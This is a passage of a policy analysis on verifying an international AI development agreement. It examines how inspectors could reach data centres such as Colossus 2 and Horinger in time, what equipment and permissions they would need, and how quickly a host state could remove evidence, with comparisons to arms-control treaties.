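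| Notice | access to a suspected site within 24 hours of the Council's decision | when the team lands, and who takes it to the site |
| Aircraft | data centres might have to be within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights | clearance numbers, flight plans, named points of entry |
| Equipment | cameras and measuring devices at declared sites | import rights, checks at the airport |
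| Residence | continuous checks on site, possibly by inspectors | residence permits, rotation of staff |

Scher and colleagues leave many details to annexes that governments would negotiate later, so travel rules could still be added. Without them, the inspected state would have to open the site within 24 hours, but nobody would have to get the team there. A government could therefore meet the deadline while the inspectors were still waiting for visas. The draft mentions visas elsewhere, forbidding governments to cancel a whistleblower's visa and listing visa bans among the penalties for a violation.

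The Council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, which would let the United States or China block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of its Executive Council vote to stop it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would go further and let signs of unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically. They argue that governments tend not to request challenge inspections of a state with a powerful protector.

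The rule on training runs would require both American and Chinese inspectors to be present for medium-sized runs in every member country, so a company in France or India could carry out such a run only if its government admitted officials from both. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without joining, as it does for the IAEA. But IAEA inspectors are international civil servants, and Taiwan might find it much harder to admit officials representing Beijing.

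### Other proposals

The idea of inspecting data centres is a few years old. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) set out a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) used New START's 18 inspections a year as a model for counting hardware.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes three uses for human inspectors. They could check all the hardware in a data centre at the outset, recheck parts of it after maintenance or a challenge, and make random visits. Frequent inspection of every AI chip would be infeasible, according to the paper, because the world already has millions of them. The paper's section on inspectors cites the INF Treaty as a precedent but does not cover visas or flights.

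*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests inspections to find undeclared groups of chips. It also proposes following an IAEA practice by checking the design of each data centre to make sure it has no hidden rooms for extra chips.

Several proposals from 2026 focus on what happens inside the building. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies the technical methods and deliberately leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which include most of the problems that could delay inspectors at a border. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes full-time auditors inside high-risk organisations, similar to the inspectors the US nuclear regulator stations at power plants.

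These auditors would need residence permits, and there would be many of them. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five people, since a week has 168 hours and staff need leave. If 100 data centres each had one American and one Chinese auditor on duty at all times, each country would need about 500 people. The INF Treaty allowed only 200 names on each inspector list.

### What the team would carry

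Inspectors would count chips, look for tampering and audit security, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). The table estimates the equipment they would need for these and the other proposed checks.

| Hand luggage | Freight | Equipment that could stay at the site |
|---|---|---|
| camera and serial-number scanner | replacement cameras and meters | tamper-evident cameras |
| laptop for testing chips' identities | server for repeating computations | recorders on network cables |
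| clamp meter for measuring current | X-ray equipment for examining sample chips | power meters on the supply lines |
| seals, and readers for sealed devices | large storage units for copied records | locked store for copied records |

A serial number is easy to fake, so the laptop matters more than the scanner. Many advanced chips contain a secret cryptographic key. The inspector's laptop sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns a signature that only its key could produce. A dummy chip or an unpowered one can't do this. Harack and colleagues warn that experts still have serious doubts about how well chips protect these keys.

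A team can learn a lot from a sample. If a fraction *f* of the chips on the register are missing or fake, the number that inspectors must check to have a 95% chance of finding at least one is

*n* = log(0.05) / log(1 − *f*)

This gives a sample of 59 chips if one in 20 is missing and 299 if one in 100 is. At two minutes a chip, one inspector would need about ten hours to check 299. The sample must be random, and the inspectors need a reliable register to draw it from.

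An inspector measures power by closing a clamp meter around a supply cable, without cutting it. A server with eight H100s, a common AI chip, can draw about 10 kilowatts, so a hall full of running servers is hard to pass off as idle. Power readings can't show what the chips are computing, and the tools for checking that are not ready. David (in Somerville) (2026) argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a pause on training agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Inspectors would then mainly have to confirm that the chips were off, which is much simpler than checking what they compute.

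Cameras, meters and recorders are most useful if they are running before anyone suspects a violation. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that inspectors would probably install their own cameras facing the chips to show whether anyone adds, removes or alters them. They also propose joint monitoring of the gates through which chips enter and leave, and judge that this could be ready in less than two years.

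Copying records is more sensitive because an inspector who came to copy logs could also take a valuable AI model. Under the draft superintelligence agreement, inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of a training facility. They would have to examine records there and leave any copies behind, perhaps in a store with two locks like the one for INF equipment.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but it cites an auditing framework whose highest level, combining short-notice visits with destructive testing of chips, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

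### Licences for the inspectors' tools

Licensing rules could stop a team from bringing its equipment even if its members had valid visas. The clearest case is the server for repeating computations, because the United States controls exports of advanced AI chips. An inspectorate would need American permission to take one to China, even for a visit that the United States had requested. China also requires licences to import some encryption products and restricts surveying by foreigners. Avellar and Grunewald recommend taking photographs that record their coordinates, which a suspicious official might treat as surveying.

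American export rules already exempt some equipment for inspections by the IAEA and the OPCW. An AI inspectorate would need the same exemption from the countries that make its equipment, and the right to import that equipment into the countries it visits. The exemption would have to cover new models of equipment quickly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect inspection procedures to need continual revision, because AI capabilities change every six to 24 months.

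The team would have less to take through customs if local suppliers could provide ordinary items such as storage units. It would still have to bring its own laptop for testing the chips, because it could hardly trust one supplied by the inspected state.

Avellar and Grunewald propose a check that would not require inspectors to cross a border. BIS would pick chips at random and give their owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. The deadline is meant to be too short for the owner to bring a chip back from another country. Owners would lose little working time, since one study of 1,056 chips found that the operator already replaced about 0.45% of them a year. The embassy would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake chip.

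The other check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known place. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond can't be more than 100 kilometres from the server. An owner can add delay to hide a chip's location, and the method doesn't work on chips that are switched off or in transit.

### What can disappear before inspectors arrive

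Digital evidence can disappear almost at once. An operator can stop a training run in minutes and continue it later from a saved copy. If the files are encrypted, destroying the key makes them unreadable in seconds.

Moving a model is nearly as fast. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. A 100-gigabit-per-second connection could send it abroad in under three minutes. It would also fit on a pocket-sized drive.

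Hardware takes longer to remove, but how much longer depends heavily on the size of the site. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms. The table's estimates for chips assume that two technicians can disconnect and remove a server in half an hour.

| Evidence | Estimated time to remove or destroy it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Running computation | minutes | someone has to give the order |
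| Encrypted files | seconds | finding every copy of the key |
| Contents of a 20-terabyte hard disk | about 22 hours | writing speed of about 250 megabytes a second |
| 24 chips | 1.5 hours with one pair of technicians | space in a van |
| 1,000 chips | about 6 hours with ten pairs | 16 tonnes to carry away |
| 100,000 chips | 26 days with ten pairs | about 1,600 tonnes, or 80 lorry loads |
| Building, transformers and cooling plant | weeks to months | heavy construction work |

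An operator could remove a thousand chips overnight. Removing 100,000 in two days would take about 130 pairs of technicians working at any one time, replacements for each shift, and a queue of lorries that a satellite could photograph. Newer racks hold 72 chips and weigh more than a tonne, but movers could wheel each one away whole after draining and disconnecting the cooling system.

Getting inspectors to a site quickly matters because challenge inspections would often be aimed at small sites, which are the hardest to find and the quickest to empty. The draft agreement covers any connected group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, so three ordinary servers would be enough. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find data centres with around 10,000 chips, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult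 to find.

The draft would let officials from a member country watch the site during the 24 hours before access and search people and vehicles as they leave. This could stop the van if the officials were already in the country, but it wouldn't stop files from leaving by cable.

Recorders installed in advance could make deleting files suspicious. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that captures all traffic between a data centre and the outside world and computes a short, timestamped fingerprint, or hash, of it. The operator must later show that its declared computations match the fingerprints, and would struggle to do so if it had deleted the files. The method can't detect an undeclared computer in another building.

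A cheating host could also swap equipment instead of just removing it. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, a server manufacturer, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly set out non-working replicas, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers that were already gone. One allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should get the names and credentials of the company's representatives in advance and test whether the machines work. Replicas take time to prepare, so a swap would be harder for a host with a day's warning than for one that knew the inspection date well in advance.

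### Where the large data centres are

Most large AI data centres are in the United States and China. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues counted AI supercomputers in 2025 and found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in their data and China about 15%. Their data covered only a minority of the world's AI supercomputers, and companies have built many more since, but these two countries would still be the obvious places for an inspectorate to open its first regional offices.

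The world's densest group of data centres is in northern Virginia, around Dulles airport, where Soviet INF inspectors used to land. Many of the newest AI sites are not there, because developers have looked elsewhere for land and electricity. Two very large sites are at Memphis, Tennessee, and at Abilene, Texas, about three hours' drive west of Dallas. A team landing at Dulles would need another flight to reach either.

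Since 2022, China has steered much of its data-centre construction towards regional hubs, including Inner Mongolia, a few hours by train from Beijing, and Guizhou, about 1,700 kilometres away. A single point of entry at Beijing would hide the team's destination for longer, as Delhi does in India, but the team would need a domestic flight to reach many of the sites. A second point of entry in the south-west would shorten the journey to Guizhou but reveal more about where the team was going.

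Other large projects are in the Gulf, particularly Abu Dhabi, and in the Malaysian state of Johor, just across the water from Singapore. A regional office in Singapore could send inspectors to Johor by road, though they would still have to cross a border. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting embassy checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand because buyers there might pass chips on.

The locations of known data centres are a poor guide to where undeclared ones might be. A few dozen chips need no more electricity than a small factory, so they could be in almost any town. A state would therefore have to choose entry points that cover its whole territory. The draft would make routine visits easier by letting the inspectorate require members to move their chips to fewer sites.

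### Finding and paying inspectors

Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers who build frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They also warn against copying the OPCW's seven-year limit on service.

Data centre technicians can count chips and electrical engineers can measure power, so an inspectorate wouldn't need frontier researchers for most of its work. It would be short of people who can read training code and recognise a forbidden method. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers. They also cite the head of an Amazon laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people in the world to build a frontier model with a very large budget.

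Paying 200 specialists $500,000 each would cost $100 million a year, roughly the OPCW's entire budget. That is about 3% of the price of the chips in a data centre with 100,000 H100s, at the 2025 price of around $31,000 each. If AI companies helped to pay, the inspectorate could afford to compete for staff, but it would then depend on the industry it was inspecting. An agreement that banned frontier training would put some of these specialists out of work, which might make them cheaper to hire.

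Most suitable candidates for inspector have worked for an AI company, may own shares in one and may want to go back. An inspector in that position has a reason to be gentle with a future employer or hard on a rival. The inspectorate could make its staff sell their shares, keep them away from former employers and require a gap before they return to the industry. Each rule would put some candidates off, but the first two would still be worth having, because losing those candidates would do much less harm than producing a finding that nobody believes.

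China might reasonably object to an American inspector who had recently worked for an American AI company, as might the United States to a Chinese inspector with a similar background. Under the draft agreement, both the requesting and the inspected state must approve the team, so a dispute over a few specialists could result in a team that can count chips but has nobody who understands the code.

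### Objections from states and companies

Harack and colleagues argue that a person walking through a data centre, using only their senses, is very unlikely to learn anything highly sensitive beyond the layout, hardware and connections that the inspection is meant to check. They contrast this with missile bases, where governments accepted inspectors despite greater risks.

Governments have more reason to worry about the layout, because an inspector's floor plan could help an attacker. Few governments would dismiss that risk after the bombing of Iran's nuclear plants. The draft agreement itself allows members, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb data centres that are being used to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues favour consolidating chips in known places partly because this makes them easier to disable. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that armed forces may not want to reveal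 where all their chips are.

Companies worry that inspections could expose their designs, customers' data and models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons because it feared losing trade secrets. The paper recommends starting with trial inspections of only the largest data centres. This would reassure smaller companies but would not cover small hidden sites.

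Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could let outsiders check compliance without exposing the secrets of states or firms. If a sealed device reported only whether a rule had been broken, an inspector might never need to see the code. But the owner and the inspectorate would both have to trust the device, and someone would still have to visit to check its seals.

The US Congress set a precedent for opening private sites to foreign inspectors in 1998, when it made companies subject to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The same law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. If Congress copied that clause for AI, other governments would surely want one too, and the largest data centres would be the easiest to describe as vital to security.

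For military and intelligence sites, the draft agreement would allow more automatic monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. This is a reasonable concession to secrecy if the monitoring devices are in place before a dispute begins. But it also gives governments a reason to put a data centre under military control if they want to keep inspectors out.

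## The timetables compared and applied to a data centre

The draft superintelligence agreement would require a state to open a suspected data centre within 24 hours of the Council's decision. Whether inspectors could reach the site by then depends on travel rules that the draft leaves to later negotiation. Negotiators could borrow from six existing sets of rules.

| | INF Treaty | New START | Chemical challenge inspection | Test ban treaty | Nuclear safeguards, Additional Protocol | Iraq, resident teams |
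|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice period | 16 hours | 32 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours before access | none |
| When the state learns the site | 4 to 24 hours after landing | up to 4 hours after landing | in the notice | in the request, days before the notice | in the notice | usually on arrival |
| Transfer limit | 9 hours from naming the site | 24 hours from naming the site | 36 hours from landing, or 24 if declared | 36 hours from landing | none | none |
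| Site warning | 9 hours | 24 hours | 48 hours, or 36 if declared | 174 hours | 24 hours | the journey, if the hosts guess |
| Visas | valid 24 months | issued within 30 days | valid 2 years | issued within 48 hours or on landing | valid 1 year | issued without delay |
| Rejecting an inspector | no reason needed for new resident monitors, listed grounds for short-visit inspectors | listed grounds only | no reason needed, 30 days' delay once accepted | no reason needed | no reason needed, immediate effect | no right to reject |
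| Delay before a new entry point takes effect | 5 months | 3 months | 30 days | 30 days | no rule | no rule |

The site warnings assume the minimum notice and hosts who take all the time the rules allow.

A government has to wait months to move a point of entry under the missile treaties, but only 30 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty.

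### Adding up the limits

Suppose that the inspectorate gives the shortest notice it can, and that everyone then uses each later limit in full.

| Inspection | Hours | Total notice | Site warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | 16 + 24 + 9 | 49 hours | 9 hours |
| New START | 32 + 4 + 24 | 60 hours | 24 hours |
| Chemical, declared site | 12 + 24 | 36 hours | 36 hours |
| Chemical, undeclared site | 12 + 36 | 48 hours | 48 hours |
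| Test ban treaty | 114 + 24 + 36 | 174 hours | 174 hours |

The 114 hours in the last row run from when the suspected state receives the request to when it receives the formal notice.

Chemical inspectors can arrive in the country on shorter notice than any other team in this table, but an undeclared chemical site gets more than five times as much warning as an INF missile base did. This is because INF hosts learned which site would be inspected only once the team was in the country.

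If the INF notice had named the site, the team could have reached it 25 hours after the notice (16 + 9) instead of 29 to 49, but the base would have had 25 hours' warning instead of nine. If chemical inspectors named an undeclared site only on landing, the site's warning would fall from 48 hours to 36 and the team would arrive no later.

Sometimes there is no reason to keep the site secret. When INF inspectors came to watch the other side destroy missiles, the inspectorate gave at least 72 hours' notice and named the site, according to the treaty text from the State Department. Surprise would have gained nothing because the other side had scheduled the destruction itself.

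Site warning also overstates what an honest host could do at a missile base. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the host had one hour from the time for naming the site to stop removing missiles, opening silos and working on warheads. A host that obeyed the rules therefore had only one of the 24 hours' warning to change anything that mattered. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no such freeze and only requires the host to record departing vehicles.

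New START allowed only one inspection on a country's territory at a time. Once a team had named a base, staff at every other base knew they would not be inspected at least until that inspection ended. In Iraq, several teams could set out on the same morning.

### Colossus 2 and Horinger

Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, belongs to SpaceXAI, and Anthropic and the software company Cursor also use it. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates data centres' size from satellite images and company filings, reports in its profile *Colossus 2* that the site held computing power equal to about 1.1 million H100 chips in mid-2026. Huawei's site at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% as much. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that it has roughly 113,000 Huawei chips, equal to 81,000 H100s, with a range of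 36,000 to 141,000. Inspectors could narrow that range considerably just by counting the chips.

One team could inspect either site with the same equipment, because the size of the random sample it needs hardly depends on the number of chips. Neither owner could remove most of the chips before a team arrived. But the people running the computers could stop a computation or delete files within minutes, so delays of hours matter at sites of this size too.

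Both sites need carefully drawn boundaries. Colossus 2 gets some of its power from gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi. Horinger has three separate zones, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* identifies cooling suited to AI in only two of them. If the inspectorate named a single zone, the hosts could move servers to another. The team would then have to name a second site, and New START's rules would give the hosts up to 24 more hours to take the team there.

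### The journey from Geneva

The calculation below assumes an inspectorate headquartered in Geneva and points of entry at Washington and Beijing. Washington is realistic because American officials already plan to receive chemical challenge inspectors at Dulles airport, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. The calculation also assumes that the inspectors are on the inspector list, have standing visas and use a chartered aircraft with a standing diplomatic clearance number. The notice period is 12 hours, as for a chemical challenge inspection.

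The distances are approximate, and the times are estimates for willing hosts who have a domestic aircraft waiting.

| Step | To Colossus 2 | To Horinger |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble the team and load the aircraft | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Fly to the point of entry | 9 hours (6,600 km) | 10 hours (8,200 km) |
| Equipment check | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Load the domestic aircraft | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
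| Domestic flight | 2 hours (1,200 km) | 1.5 hours (410 km) |
| Unload | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Drive to the site | 0.5 hours (10 km) | 1 hour (45 km) |
| Total | 22 hours | 23 hours |

The drive in Memphis is short because the address Data Center Map gives for Colossus 2 is close to the airport. Hohhot's existing airport is about 14 kilometres east of the city, according to China Daily's *Air transportation*, and the Horinger New Area is about 30 kilometres to the south-west.

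A team from Geneva could therefore meet the draft agreement's 24-hour deadline, but with only two hours to spare at Memphis and one at Horinger. A thunderstorm or a flat battery in a loading truck could delay the team enough to miss the deadline.

### Four ways of sending the team

Without standing permissions, the inspectors would have to get visas and a flight clearance after the demand. The calculation assumes that both applications go in at once, and that the visas take ten days and the clearance takes 72 hours. The team packs while it waits.

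A gateway would put the team and its equipment within two hours' flight of the point of entry. Toronto and Seoul would both be close enough, if Canada and South Korea agreed. Resident inspectors could live in the capital or near the site. Their times in the table include an hour to get ready and are based on an agreement that lets them set out without a notice period, using equipment already in the country.

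| Arrangement | Demand to Colossus 2 | Demand to Horinger | Hours removed | What then limits arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case permission | 256 hours | 257 hours | – | visas |
| Standing visas only | 88 hours | 89 hours | 168 | flight clearance |
| Standing visas and clearance number, team from Geneva | 22 hours | 23 hours | 66 | the long flight |
| The same permissions, team from a gateway | 19 hours | 19 hours | 3 or 4 | the notice period |
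| Inspectors resident in the capital | 6 hours | 6 hours | 13 | domestic travel |
| Inspectors resident near the site | 1.5 hours | 2 hours | 4 or 4.5 | getting ready and driving |

Each "hours removed" figure shows the time saved compared with the row above. Standing visas save the most time, followed by the clearance number and then residence in the capital. Moving the resident inspectors close to the site saves slightly more time than a gateway does.

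This ranking depends on the order in which the inspectorate obtains the arrangements. Getting the clearance number first would save no time, because the team would still be waiting for visas when an ordinary flight clearance came through. The visa figure is also the least certain in the table. If a friendly consulate issued visas in two days, standing visas alone would save no time, because the team would still have to wait for the flight clearance.

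A gateway saves little time here because of the notice period. The team could land eight hours after the demand but has to wait until hour 12. With New START's 32-hour notice, a team would reach either site at hour 39 whether it came from Geneva or from nearby. The four spare hours still allow for delays in packing or loading. The team would arrive sooner only if negotiators agreed a notice period shorter than 12 hours.

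A gateway doesn't reduce the site warning either. If the notice names the site 12 hours before landing, the people there have 19 hours' warning wherever the team sets out from. Naming the site on landing instead would cut the warning to seven hours without delaying the team's arrival.

Inspectors living in the capital would have to tell the hosts their destination about five hours ahead if they needed an official flight. They could give less warning by travelling as ordinary passengers, either on the two-to-three-hour train from Beijing to Hohhot or on an airline flight from Washington to Memphis. Inspectors living in Memphis or Hohhot could wait until they reached the gate to name the site, though someone watching their office might guess where they were going.

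### A closer airport and a slower host

A team from Geneva might reach the data centre in about 19 hours instead of 23 if China named Hohhot's new airport, which is nearer to the site, as a point of entry. The airport is in the Horinger New Area itself and was preparing to open in late 2025, according to China Daily's *Hohhot Shengle International Airport completes test flight* (2025). It can take the largest aircraft.

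But the inspectorate has to file the flight plan, which includes the destination airport, six hours before take-off. The Chinese government would see a flight heading for Hohhot and could guess which site the inspectors would visit. Horinger would then have about 19 hours' warning, compared with seven if the site is named on landing. Landing at Memphis would have the same drawback. Entering through a capital adds a few hours of travel but leaves the host government unsure which of many sites will be inspected.

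The estimates so far assume that the hosts hurry. If the agreement copied New START's 24-hour transfer limit and the hosts used all of it, a team from Geneva that named the site on landing would reach Colossus 2 at hour 39 and Horinger at hour 40. A 12-hour limit from landing would bring these down to hours 27 and 28. If hosts are slow, a shorter transfer limit could save three or four times as much time as a gateway. A 12-hour limit would leave honest hosts a five-hour margin over the estimated time for the equipment check and transfer. A nine-hour limit would leave them only two hours, and bad weather would probably make them miss the deadline occasionally.

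### Changing one assumption at a time

The next calculations start from the team that leaves Geneva with standing permissions and meets willing hosts. Each changes one thing.

| Change | Arrival at Colossus 2 | Arrival at Horinger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 hours | 23 hours |
| A country on the way refuses overflight just before take-off | 29 hours | 31 hours |
| The team waits for a substitute specialist, one day away | 46 hours | 47 hours |
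| The team waits for freight that is a day late | 46 hours | 47 hours |

**Overflight.** Switzerland has no coast, so an aircraft leaving Geneva needs at least one other country's permission. The direct route to Beijing also crosses Russia. If Russia refused, the aircraft could go south through the Caucasus and Kazakhstan, which would add about two hours. A detour on the Atlantic route might add one hour. Most of the delay in the table comes from having to file a new flight plan six hours before departure. If the refusal came while the team was still packing, or if the inspected state accepted an amended plan at once, the detour would be the only delay.

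A gateway helps more here than in the earlier table. An aircraft can fly from Toronto to Washington, or from Seoul to Beijing across the Yellow Sea, without passing over a third country. The inspectorate would then depend on the gateway's host, as the United States depended on Germany and Japan under New START, but not on every government along the route from Switzerland to China.

The effect of rejecting a specialist depends almost entirely on when the rejection takes effect. Under the chemical rules, a last-minute objection would come too late to change the team or delay it. Under the nuclear rules, a rejection takes effect immediately. The team could leave without the specialist and arrive on time, perhaps with nobody who can read training code. Waiting for a substitute who is already on the inspector list would add only that person's travel time. If nobody else on the list has the skill,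 a new person would need about a month for acceptance and a visa under the chemical rules, and possibly more than four months under the Additional Protocol.

**Freight.** A day's delay to the freight matters only if the inspectors can't begin without it. Their hand luggage can hold what they need to test a sample of chips and measure power, and they can fetch the rest later. They might have to wait for X-ray equipment or a server for repeating computations. Storing these at the point of entry, as the INF parties stored their radiation detectors, would remove the delay.

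Inspectors could face a further delay at Colossus 2 because a private company owns it. If the owner of a site refuses a chemical challenge inspection, the Bureau of Industry and Security helps the Justice Department seek a criminal warrant, and the warrant's terms may affect the inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the greatest possible access but lets a government take account of its constitutional duties on searches, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. The convention allows up to 108 hours between landing and access at an undeclared site, which gives a judge time to consider the warrant request. Under a 12-hour limit, the judge might have to rule overnight unless the owner had consented in advance as a condition of a licence.

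### Two states, many states and one defeated state

Most of the travel rules barely change from treaty to treaty. INF, New START, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the test ban treaty all use standing clearance numbers and require the host to approve a flight plan three hours before departure. The same rule suited two superpowers and later a convention with 193 members, which suggests it would suit an AI agreement too. Russia, Syria, Iran and Iraq each kept inspectors out by a political decision, without relying on missing paperwork. Standing permissions prevent unintended delays and make deliberate ones easier to recognise, but they can't force a government to admit inspectors.

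Treaties between two states gave the host fewer grounds for rejecting inspectors on short visits. Both sides sent teams, so their costs could roughly balance, and New START therefore required the host to pay for the visitors' meals, lodging and transport. The OPCW, by contrast, reimburses its hosts. Overflight was the weak point because the treaties did not bind the countries between the two states.

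Agreements among many states can bind the countries inspectors travel through and allow a rejected inspector to be replaced by someone of another nationality. But keeping the site secret is harder than under a two-state treaty, where nobody else has to know. The OPCW's director-general must tell the Executive Council the location of a challenge inspection at least 12 hours before the team lands. Naming the site only on landing would therefore mean withholding it from the governments that oversee the inspectorate.

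Rules among many states are also harder to revise. The INF parties could agree on practical improvements without formally amending the treaty, and repeatedly did. The test ban treaty has a quick procedure for technical changes, but it doesn't cover the part of the Protocol that governs inspections, according to the treaty text from the CTBTO. Changing a transfer limit there would take an amendment conference at which a majority of all the parties voted in favour and none voted against, so a single government could block the change.

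The terms imposed on Iraq gave inspectors the fastest access. Inspectors living there could reach a nearby site in about the time estimated for inspectors living in Memphis or Hohhot. The United States and China would have to accept such terms voluntarily, and each would host inspections as well as conduct them.
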